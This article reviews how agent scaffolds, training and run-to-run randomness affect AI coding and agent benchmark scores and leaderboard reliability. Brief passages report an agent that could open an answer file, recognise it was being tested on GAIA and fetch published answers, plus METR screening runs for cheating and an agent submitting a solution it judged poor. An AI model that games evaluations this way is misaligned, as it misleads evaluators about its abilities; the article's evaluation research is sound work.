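The choice of policy changes which company appears to be ahead. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, while GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points on the developers' own figures. The Terminus-2 result is better for comparing the models under the same conditions. Neither comparison is a reliable guide to choosing between Codex and Claude Code, because CAIS didn't run the Claude models in Claude Code and the developers' figures come from different set-ups.

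Scores also differ between common scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite a score of 45.9% for Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro in SEAL, a standardized scaffold for that benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. CAIS reports 51.4% in Terminus-2. An evaluator might therefore conclude that common scaffolds underrate Opus 4.5 by about 10 points after using only SEAL, or by about 4 points after using only Terminus-2. These figures come from separate evaluations, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference.

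### METR's comparison

METR found no clear advantage for native scaffolds when it compared time horizons (task lengths in human working time) in February 2026. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in a scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

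METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using Meridian Labs' Inspect SWE extension. It added messages with the agent's remaining token count, and it retried requests that timed out. Where a model did much worse in its native scaffold, a METR researcher read the transcripts to look for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those attempts. The researcher also screened all the runs for cheating.

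METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. GPT-5 had the longer horizon in Codex in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant. The test therefore doesn't support the idea that native scaffolds are much better on these tasks, but it can't rule out a moderate advantage.

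One possible objection is that native scaffolds need more tokens. METR allowed 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, whatever the scaffold. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

METR's transcripts suggest another reason why the native scaffolds had no advantage. Developers build these products mainly for people who check in on the agent, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user could have told either agent to continue. METR's result is therefore better evidence about autonomous work than about the products as people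 normally use them.

METR tested the general version of GPT-5 and notes that GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using Codex, though it doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. Earlier checks with other models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, had found no major improvement over METR's scaffolds either.

In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each native scaffold with the better of these two general ones rather than with one common scaffold. This is closer to the policy of finding the best scaffold for each model, and it suggests that even a short search can remove much of the disadvantage of a general scaffold.

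Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but Claude Code gave it no measurable gain on METR's tasks. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baseline scaffolds. If Claude Code were far better for Opus 4.5 than any general scaffold, METR should have seen a clear gain too, so much of the CORE-Bench gain probably came from weaknesses in CORE-Agent. Vals AI's tests are consistent with this, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in their native scaffolds. Evaluators who use a common scaffold can check for such weaknesses by also running a few models in their native scaffolds, as CAIS did for GPT-5.4.

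### How training can fit a model to a scaffold

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times inside a scaffold, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. These actions include calls to that scaffold's tools and responses to its error messages, so the model learns to use the scaffold while learning the task.

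Some developers train their models in the scaffold of the product they sell. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the Laguna models train in the same scaffold that customers use, with the same tools and message format. Any change to the product therefore also changes the training.

A direct measurement of the effect comes from Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a scaffold into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the format of tool outputs, the management of context and the workflow. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. Then they trained one copy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in a single scaffold and another copy in a balanced selection of 18. On a benchmark of general office and computer tasks, the two copies scored as follows:

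| Training | The single training scaffold | 18 scaffolds that neither copy trained in | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The copy trained in one scaffold scored almost 12 points lower in unfamiliar scaffolds. The copy trained in many lost only 1 point, so the unfamiliar scaffolds can't have been much harder in themselves, and most of the first copy's loss must come from how it was trained. Training in many scaffolds lowered the second copy's score in the original scaffold by just 0.2 points. A developer can therefore avoid most of this specialization with little loss in performance, although the second copy still scored about 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the original scaffold.

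Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, show what can go wrong in an unfamiliar scaffold. They trained small Qwen models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, where the command `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` moves an agent to a drawer. For the test, they merged 13 tools into 5 and renamed them, so the same step became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt explained the new format.

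After the change, a model with 7 billion parameters trained with only brief tool descriptions succeeded in 2.7% of the tasks. The same model without any of this training succeeded in 13.5%, so the training had made it worse at using the new tools. With a different training method, 81.2% of the model's calls had an invalid format, and it often invented plausible tool names such as `GoTo`. Models trained with fuller descriptions and a list of currently valid tools did much better. One of them wrote 95.7% of its calls in a valid format, and its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%.

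Kim and colleagues also tested whether a better scaffold can make up for training in a poor one, by giving the extra descriptions and hints to models that had trained without them. In one comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.7 to 22.5 points lower than when it had the same help throughout training. This is a problem for evaluators who search for the best scaffold after training, because extra help may not improve a model that has never learned to use it. But the experiments cover only two small models and mostly one simulated environment, and larger models may adapt more easily.

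How much a model gains from training in a scaffold depends on how well it can use that scaffold at the start. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, took a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and trained separate copies of it in four coding scaffolds. They placed a relay between each scaffold and the model to record every call, so they didn't have to change the scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, each copy scored as follows in the scaffold it had trained in:

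| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The original model nearly always failed in Codex, which Xu and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar tools and rules for submitting work. It scored highest in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, where training added almost nothing. But it scored nearly as high in Pi, so its native scaffold gave it only a small advantage. Xu and colleagues tested each trained copy only in the scaffold it was trained in, so their results don't show whether training in Codex would lower a model's score elsewhere.

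Other studies found that specialization can be severe. *Orchard* (2026) tested Scale-SWE, a model that produced only invalid output outside its native scaffold. It would score zero in a common scaffold, whatever its programming ability. *DCAS* (2026) found that every base model varied less across scaffolds than any model further trained on agent transcripts, which also suggests that training creates much of the fit between model and scaffold.

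Several developers now vary the scaffold during training to prevent this. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in only one scaffold can come to depend on the order in which that scaffold presents the history, or on its signals for when to reflect and stop. The developers therefore train KAT-Coder-V2.5 in several scaffolds, including mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek trains its model in multiple versions of Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and its own scaffold. Varied training reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Harness-S* (2026), which uses another method of varied training, reports gains that carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but the model still scored lower in those scaffolds than in the one used for training.

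These practices make it harder to call any scaffold neutral. No model company owns mini-SWE-agent, but KAT-Coder was trained in it and Laguna's training data includes transcripts from it. Other models on a leaderboard that uses mini-SWE-agent may not have been trained with it. Similarly, Claude Code is native only to Anthropic's models, but DeepSeek's model has also been trained in it. To measure how well models perform in an unfamiliar scaffold, an evaluator would have to build a new one and keep it private.

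The studies make Kapoor's first explanation for the CORE-Bench result plausible, since they show that training in a scaffold can produce gains of that kind. They don't confirm it, because they all used open models and none examined how Anthropic trained Opus 4.5. Kapoor expects such training to give model companies an advantage over independent scaffold developers, who can't adjust the models. That would also strengthen the case for testing models in their native scaffolds, since customers would have more reason to use those scaffolds.

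### What evaluators should disclose

Supporters of all four policies can agree that a published score should come with a description of the scaffold. Kapoor asks AI companies to name the scaffold behind each result, which most of them didn't do in 2025. Zhang and colleagues want much more detail. They propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Execution | the machine, file and network access, and limits on time and steps |
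| Tools | the list of tools, their format and how errors appear to the model |
| Context | the maximum length, and what the scaffold summarizes, retrieves or remembers |
| Scheduling | the agent's loop and the rules for retrying, delegating and stopping |
| Observability | the logs, and whether others can use them to investigate failures |
| Verification | checks on the model's outputs and on the final answer |
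| Governance | permissions, the handling of passwords and keys, and points where a person must approve an action |

Several of these items, including retries, network access, time limits and the treatment of malformed replies, have changed results in the evaluations that used HAL, Inspect and Terminal-Bench. Under the proposal, a company could keep its own scaffold if it described it. For studies that vary the scaffold, Zhang and colleagues set a minimum of two models in two scaffolds and ask evaluators to report how often the models' order changes.

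A complete card still wouldn't make scores from different scaffolds comparable. If OpenAI and Anthropic both published one for their SWE-Bench Pro results, readers would know how the two set-ups differed, but not how much of the 4.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came from those differences. To find out, someone would have to run both models in the same scaffolds.

Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop developers from choosing whichever scaffold gives their model the highest score. A company can try twenty scaffolds, publish the best score and accurately describe the scaffold that produced it. The card has no field for how many scaffolds a developer tried, or for whether the developer trained the model in the reported scaffold. Both fields would be useful, though outsiders usually couldn't check the answers.

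## How much do scores vary when everything is held fixed?

An evaluator who copies every setting on a complete Harness Card and runs the same model on the same tasks will usually still get a slightly different score. Run-to-run variance is the spread of scores across such repeated runs. It limits how small a difference between two models a benchmark can detect, whichever scaffold the evaluator chooses.

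### Sources of randomness

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one at random. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt produces the same reply.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, those last digits can decide which one the software picks. Evaluators who buy access to a model can't control the batch size, which depends on how busy the provider is, and on many reasoning models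 they can't set the temperature either.

The environment adds more randomness. Websites change between runs, and a command that barely finishes within its time limit in one run may time out in the next. In TAU-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and its wording can vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists the scoring function as a source of randomness.

### How one token changes a rollout

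In a long rollout, each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a small early difference can affect everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces an example from SWE-bench Verified. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Django `Paginator` object. In two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code.

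In the first run, the agent then guessed the file's location correctly and searched only that file, but it put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task. One pair of runs can't prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, since the runs could also have diverged by chance at any later step.

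Such early splits are typical. With the model DeepSWE-preview, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by token 5 at the recommended temperature and by token 56 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 thus delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens in rollouts that are thousands of tokens long.

A single later decision can also determine the result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 30 times to download records from a simulated data service, with newly generated data each time. The model always began by requesting page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In 14 attempts it eventually tried page 1 and then completed the task perfectly. In the other 16 it repeated the same request four to nine times and submitted an empty result.

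### Sixty thousand rollouts

To measure how far scores move, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two scaffolds, at two temperatures each. They repeated each of these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. One scaffold was their own minimal nano-agent, which no model could have trained in. The other was R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation over ten runs in R2E-Gym:

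| Model | At its recommended temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Across all twelve configurations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A researcher who ran an old and a new version of an agent once each could therefore see a gain of 2 or 3 points when nothing had improved.

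Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. The spread was slightly larger in four of them, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 15 points in R2E-Gym and 11 in nano-agent, while Devstral-2 scored about the same either way. Release 1 of mini-SWE-agent used temperature 0 for every model that accepts it, so it may have lowered some models' scores much more than others'.

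The choice of scaffold could matter far more than chance. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, almost 29 points more than in R2E-Gym.

### Which tasks, and which run

A benchmark score is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. If its n tasks are a random sample and a system solves a share p of them, the standard error of the score is

√[p(1 − p) / n]

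At p = 0.68, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 6.6 percentage points for 50 tasks and 2.1 for 500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply such statistics to language models. The formula slightly understates the error for SWE-bench Verified, because almost half of its tasks come from Django and tasks from the same project tend to be similar.

This standard error combines two kinds of uncertainty, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks. Prediction noise is the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. To separate them, suppose the system has its own probability pᵢ of solving each task i. Then

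p(1 − p) = V + W

where V is the variance of pᵢ across tasks and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the evaluator runs every task k times and averages the results, the standard error becomes

√[V/n + W/(nk)]

Repeating the tasks reduces only the second term. Adding tasks reduces both.

For example, one run of Devstral-2 in nano-agent has a total standard error of 2.2 points (p = 0.635, n = 500). The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, so prediction noise accounts for about a quarter of the variance and data noise for the rest. Averaging ten runs reduces the prediction noise from 1.1 points to 0.35, but the total standard error falls only from 2.2 to 1.9.

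Ten runs therefore help a great deal in measuring how well the system does on these 500 bugs (for example, to test whether a change to the scaffold improved the system), but much less in measuring how well it fixes Python bugs in general.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the comparison can be much more precise than either score. A task that both systems fail lowers both scores but leaves the difference unchanged. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If system A alone solves b tasks and system B alone solves c, the difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly

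√(b + c) / n

Suppose A solves 350 of 500 tasks and B solves 330, with 30 tasks solved only by A and 10 only by B. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. A paired calculation, which compares A and B on each task, gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which makes the gap convincing. Readers can do the paired calculation only if evaluators publish the result for each task.

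In Vals AI's bash-only results, Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 97.0% to 96.4%, but this 0.6-point gap is smaller than its standard error, even when the models are compared task by task. The unpaired standard error is about 1.1 points. For the paired one, Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and DeepSeek failed 18. DeepSeek solved all 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, and Opus 5 missed four of them. Only DeepSeek solved those four, so for Opus 5 to have three fewer failures overall, it must have solved at least seven tasks that DeepSeek failed. That makes the paired standard error at least 0.7 points.

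More runs could show which model is better on these 500 tasks. The usual formula for the number of runs each system needs is

2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference to detect. The number 1.96 stands for the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For σ = 1.5 points, a typical value in their experiments, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a 5-point difference takes 2 runs per system, a 2-point difference 9, and a 1-point difference 36.

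Scores near 100% have less room to vary, so distinguishing Opus 5 from DeepSeek V4 Pro would take at most about 28 runs of each model if the true gap is 0.6 points. At Vals AI's costs per task, those runs would cost about $18,000 for Opus 5 and $1,400 for DeepSeek. Few customers would pay that much to detect such a small difference on a benchmark with known faults.

### What happened when evaluators ran the same test again

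HAL's two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified Mini scored 54% and 68%. Princeton University reports this as 61% plus or minus 7 points and calls the range a confidence interval, but its ends are just the two scores. If the runs differ only by chance, a third run would score between them about one time in three. A 95% confidence interval should be much wider.

HAL's front page shows the better score from the two runs alongside their average cost. Opus 4.1 ties with Claude Sonnet 4.5 there and appears above it in second place. On the benchmark's own page, Opus 4.1 is third, 7 points behind.

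A gap of 14 points is large even for 50 tasks. With the noisiest configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the difference between two runs of this size would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. The gap between HAL's two runs may be due to chance, or something may have changed between them. One run cost $913 and the other $1,790, but a difference in cost alone is weak evidence of a change, because two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same benchmark cost $87 and $209 and both scored 24%.

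Zhang, Motaali and colleagues provide another case. They tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with TAU-bench, on 15 customer-service tasks for an online shop. All models ran at temperature 0 with the same simulated customer, played by Claude Haiku 4.5. The average scores were as follows:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
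| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Sonnet 4.6 with tool calling scored 0.733 in one run and 0.867 in a second run under identical settings, because two of the 15 tasks changed from failure to success. That change of 0.133 is at least as large as 12 of the 18 differences between scaffolds in the table (six pairs of scaffolds for each of three models). The low scores with ReAct are more credible than the other differences because all three models did worst with it. But even the largest gap, 0.267 for GPT-4o, comes from only four tasks, and the researchers found no significant difference between any model's best and worst scaffold.

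In a small test, an unusual result on one task can create a lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 after a single run. One task contributed a difference of 0.300 because the other configuration did unusually badly on it. The lead disappeared after three runs of each configuration.

A stable average can also hide results that vary widely on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on a set of coding scenarios. The model's overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of 32 test cases, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but a customer who needs one particular job done would still notice them.

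Scores from newer systems can vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* had GPT-6 Astra operate a computer through Codex on 50 tasks, five times each. The model fully solved 42 tasks in every run, two in four of the five runs and six in none. These counts imply a standard deviation between runs of about 1 percentage point. The uncertainty from having only 50 tasks is almost 5 points, so further repeats would add very little precision and the money would be better spent on more tasks.

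Repeating a benchmark run tends to change the order only of agents with similar scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, ran eight agents three times on every task. The standard deviation of an agent's overall score ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same two agents came first and second in every round, and the same one came last. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order, always among agents with similar averages. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) similarly found that its leading configuration and the gap between its two tiers held up across repeats, but the order within each tier remained uncertain.

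### Measuring consistency

Variation between runs also affects how useful an agent is to a customer. Suppose agent A solves the same 30 of 50 tasks every time, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task. Both average 60%, but a customer can learn which jobs to give agent A, and has to check everything agent B does.

One way to express run-to-run variation is pass^k (read "pass-hat-k"), the share of tasks that a system solves in all of k attempts, whereas pass@k is the share it solves at least once. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Getting the pass@5 result in practice would require someone to pick out the correct attempts. If every task had been equally hard for the system, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%, so much of its score came from tasks it solved reliably.

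HAL's team has made consistency part of a broader measure of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 TAU-bench airline tasks five times, at temperature 0 where possible. The team excluded another 24 airline tasks because they contained errors.

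The study groups twelve measures under four headings:

- Consistency is how similar repeated runs are in their results, actions and costs.
- Robustness is how much accuracy remains after tool failures, changes of data format or rewording of the task.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

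The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

For the consistency of results, the formula is

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. With five runs, a task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. It counts as 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and as 0.04 if the runs split three to two. GPT-6 Astra's results in *cua-speedrun* would give 0.97. The formula can also be written as C = 1 − 4 × the average of p̂(1 − p̂), so it measures the same variation between runs as W above.

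The team corrected this formula after four readers found a mistake. The original version, still described in Princeton University's *Methodology*, divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate. But it calculated the two variances differently, so with five runs the ratio was always 1.25 for a task with mixed results. This gave a consistency of −0.25, which the software set to 0, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported consistency between 30% and 75% in *New Paper*, which announced the first version of the study. Those figures are not comparable with the current ones.

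On Princeton University's current dashboard, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency of results, averaged over the two benchmarks. Agents are more consistent in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they take them (0.58 to 0.78). Consistency also depends on the benchmark. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, with accuracy of 62.8% and 79.5%.

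### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

The study found that over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and hardly any on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Results on the two benchmarks may differ because GAIA agents search the live web, while TAU-bench agents work with a simulated database.

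The comparison with accuracy is hard to interpret because the corrected consistency formula is not entirely independent of accuracy, although the study describes its measures as independent. An agent that solves 99% of tasks on average must score at least 0.96 because it fails too rarely to be very inconsistent, while one that solves half can score anything from 0 to 1. Consistency should therefore rise almost automatically as accuracy approaches 100%. On the dashboard, the four agents with accuracy above 74% all score at least 0.81. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80, largely because it fails most tasks every time. The ten in between score 0.55 to 0.73.

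The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs often give lopsided results by chance. Consistency scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies with different numbers of runs.

The team also tested only one scaffold per benchmark. Before the final version of the paper, they found that the scaffold used for GAIA, the HAL generalist agent, could open a file containing the answers. It could also tell from file names that it was being tested on GAIA, and it often went to websites that published the answers. The team fixed all three problems. An agent that looks up an answer will tend to succeed every time, so such leaks can raise consistency as well as accuracy. The best GAIA scores on HAL's main leaderboard come from the same scaffold and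 may be too high for this reason.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they expect unsupervised, high-stakes work to need 99.9% to 99.999%. They also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the first version of their paper continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

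## How reliably can an agent leaderboard rank models?

Rabanser and colleagues measure whether one agent behaves the same way each time. A leaderboard needs a different kind of reliability, which is that the models should stay in the same order when tested on other tasks of the same kind. If readers take the leaderboard as a ranking of models, the order should also stay the same with other scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how far HAL's rankings meet this standard.

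Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. Some examiners are strict with everyone, which doesn't change the order of the pupils. Others prefer a certain style of writing, which helps some pupils and hurts others. The method estimates how much each source contributes to the spread of marks, then predicts how reliable the marks would be with more questions or examiners. On an agent leaderboard, the models are the pupils, the tasks are the questions and the scaffolds are the examiners.

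### Where the differences come from

A variance component is the amount of variation in scores that comes from one source. For a single benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimate these:

- Model (σ²M): some models are better than others, averaged over all tasks and scaffolds.
- Task (σ²I): some tasks are harder for every system.
- Scaffold (σ²A): some scaffolds raise or lower every model's score by the same amount.
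- Model and task (σ²IM): some models are unusually good at particular tasks.
- Model and scaffold (σ²MA): some models suit particular scaffolds. This is the variance of the interaction term i from the first section.
- Task and scaffold (σ²IA): some scaffolds suit particular tasks.
- The remainder (σ²e): chance differences between runs, plus anything peculiar to one model on one task in one scaffold.

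Suppose every model attempts the same n_i tasks in the same n_a scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting model ranking is

σ²M / (σ²M + σ²IM/n_i + σ²MA/n_a + σ²e/(n_i n_a))

The numerator is the variation the evaluator wants to measure. The denominator adds everything else that can change the order of the models. Using more tasks reduces the second term in the denominator, because a model's lucky and unlucky tasks average out. Only using more scaffolds reduces the third term, while more tasks or more scaffolds reduce the last.

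The scaffold's uniform effect (σ²A) doesn't appear because it shifts every model's score equally, leaving the gaps between models unchanged. Task difficulty is absent for the same reason. Both effects do appear when models run in different scaffolds or on different tasks, since one model may then have had a better scaffold or easier tasks.

### An invented example

Let σ²M = 1, σ²IM = 1, σ²MA = 0.8 and σ²e = 3.29. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.03) = 0.69. Other designs give the following:

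| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 17 | 6 | 102 | 0.82 |

An unlimited number of tasks would add only 0.02, because nearly all the remaining error comes from how well each model suits each scaffold. An evaluator who can run about 100 attempts per model can rank models far more reliably with 17 tasks in six scaffolds than with 100 tasks in one.

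A reliability coefficient is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that a leaderboard puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the models' true abilities and the errors are normally distributed, that chance is ½ + arcsin(√reliability)/π, which is 50% for a reliability of 0, 81% for 0.69 and 88% for 0.86. It is lower for two models that are close in ability.

### Systems and models on HAL

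Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 29,923 HAL rollouts, which cover 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They count a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The table gives their median estimates.

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Systems | Reliability for models | Same, with unlimited tasks | Reliability for systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
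| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

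The two kinds of reliability differ because they treat the scaffold differently. A customer who is choosing between complete systems benefits from a good scaffold, and from a good match between model and scaffold, so for systems both σ²A and σ²MA move to the top line:

(σ²M + σ²A + σ²MA) / (σ²M + σ²A + σ²MA + (σ²IM + σ²IA + σ²e)/n_i)

In the invented example, with σ²A = 0.5 and σ²IA = 1 added, ranking systems on 50 tasks has a reliability of 0.96. How well a model suits its scaffold counts as part of a system's performance, but it is a source of error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general. On Online Mind2Web, the estimates imply that HAL orders about 95% of random pairs of systems correctly, but only about 63% of random pairs of models.

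The published model reliabilities seem to be for a test in a single scaffold, although HAL used two or three on each benchmark. The published figure for GAIA is 0.318, and with the study's average variance estimates, the formula gives 0.34 for one scaffold and 0.51 for two. When all the models have run in both scaffolds, each model's average score across the two should therefore rank them more reliably than the table suggests.

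Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two randomly chosen scaffolds agree about the same models on the same tasks:

(σ²M + σ²IM/n_i) / (σ²M + σ²IM/n_i + σ²MA + σ²e/n_i)

It is 0.54 in the invented example with 50 tasks. Among HAL's nine benchmarks, it is highest for CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947), and lowest for Online Mind2Web, at 0.15 (0.004 to 0.577). The Online Mind2Web interval is so wide that the two web scaffolds may agree moderately well or hardly at all.

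A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, after accounting for the overall performance of each scaffold and model, success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Someone who needs a particular task done can therefore learn less from a benchmark average than the high reliability for systems suggests.

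A leaderboard can rank models reliably even if their scores are unreliable. If a company requires extra safeguards once a model solves half of the tasks, a scaffold that adds five points to every model's score can change that decision without changing the ranking. When a score is compared with a fixed threshold like this, σ²A, σ²I and σ²IA all count as error. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute reliability, the reliability of the scores, was consistently lower than ranking reliability and close to zero on several benchmarks. They conclude that HAL's data can't support absolute claims, such as that a model has reached a threshold.

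### More tasks, more scaffolds or more benchmarks

Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, which is the gain on TAU-bench Airline. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the gain would be 0.005. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same kind of limit for benchmarks in which language models grade the answers. Each grader may favour certain systems, and adding test items cannot remove the error this causes.

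To rank models across different kinds of task, an evaluator can also spread the tasks over several benchmarks. A model's particular strength on one benchmark also counts as error in such a ranking. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

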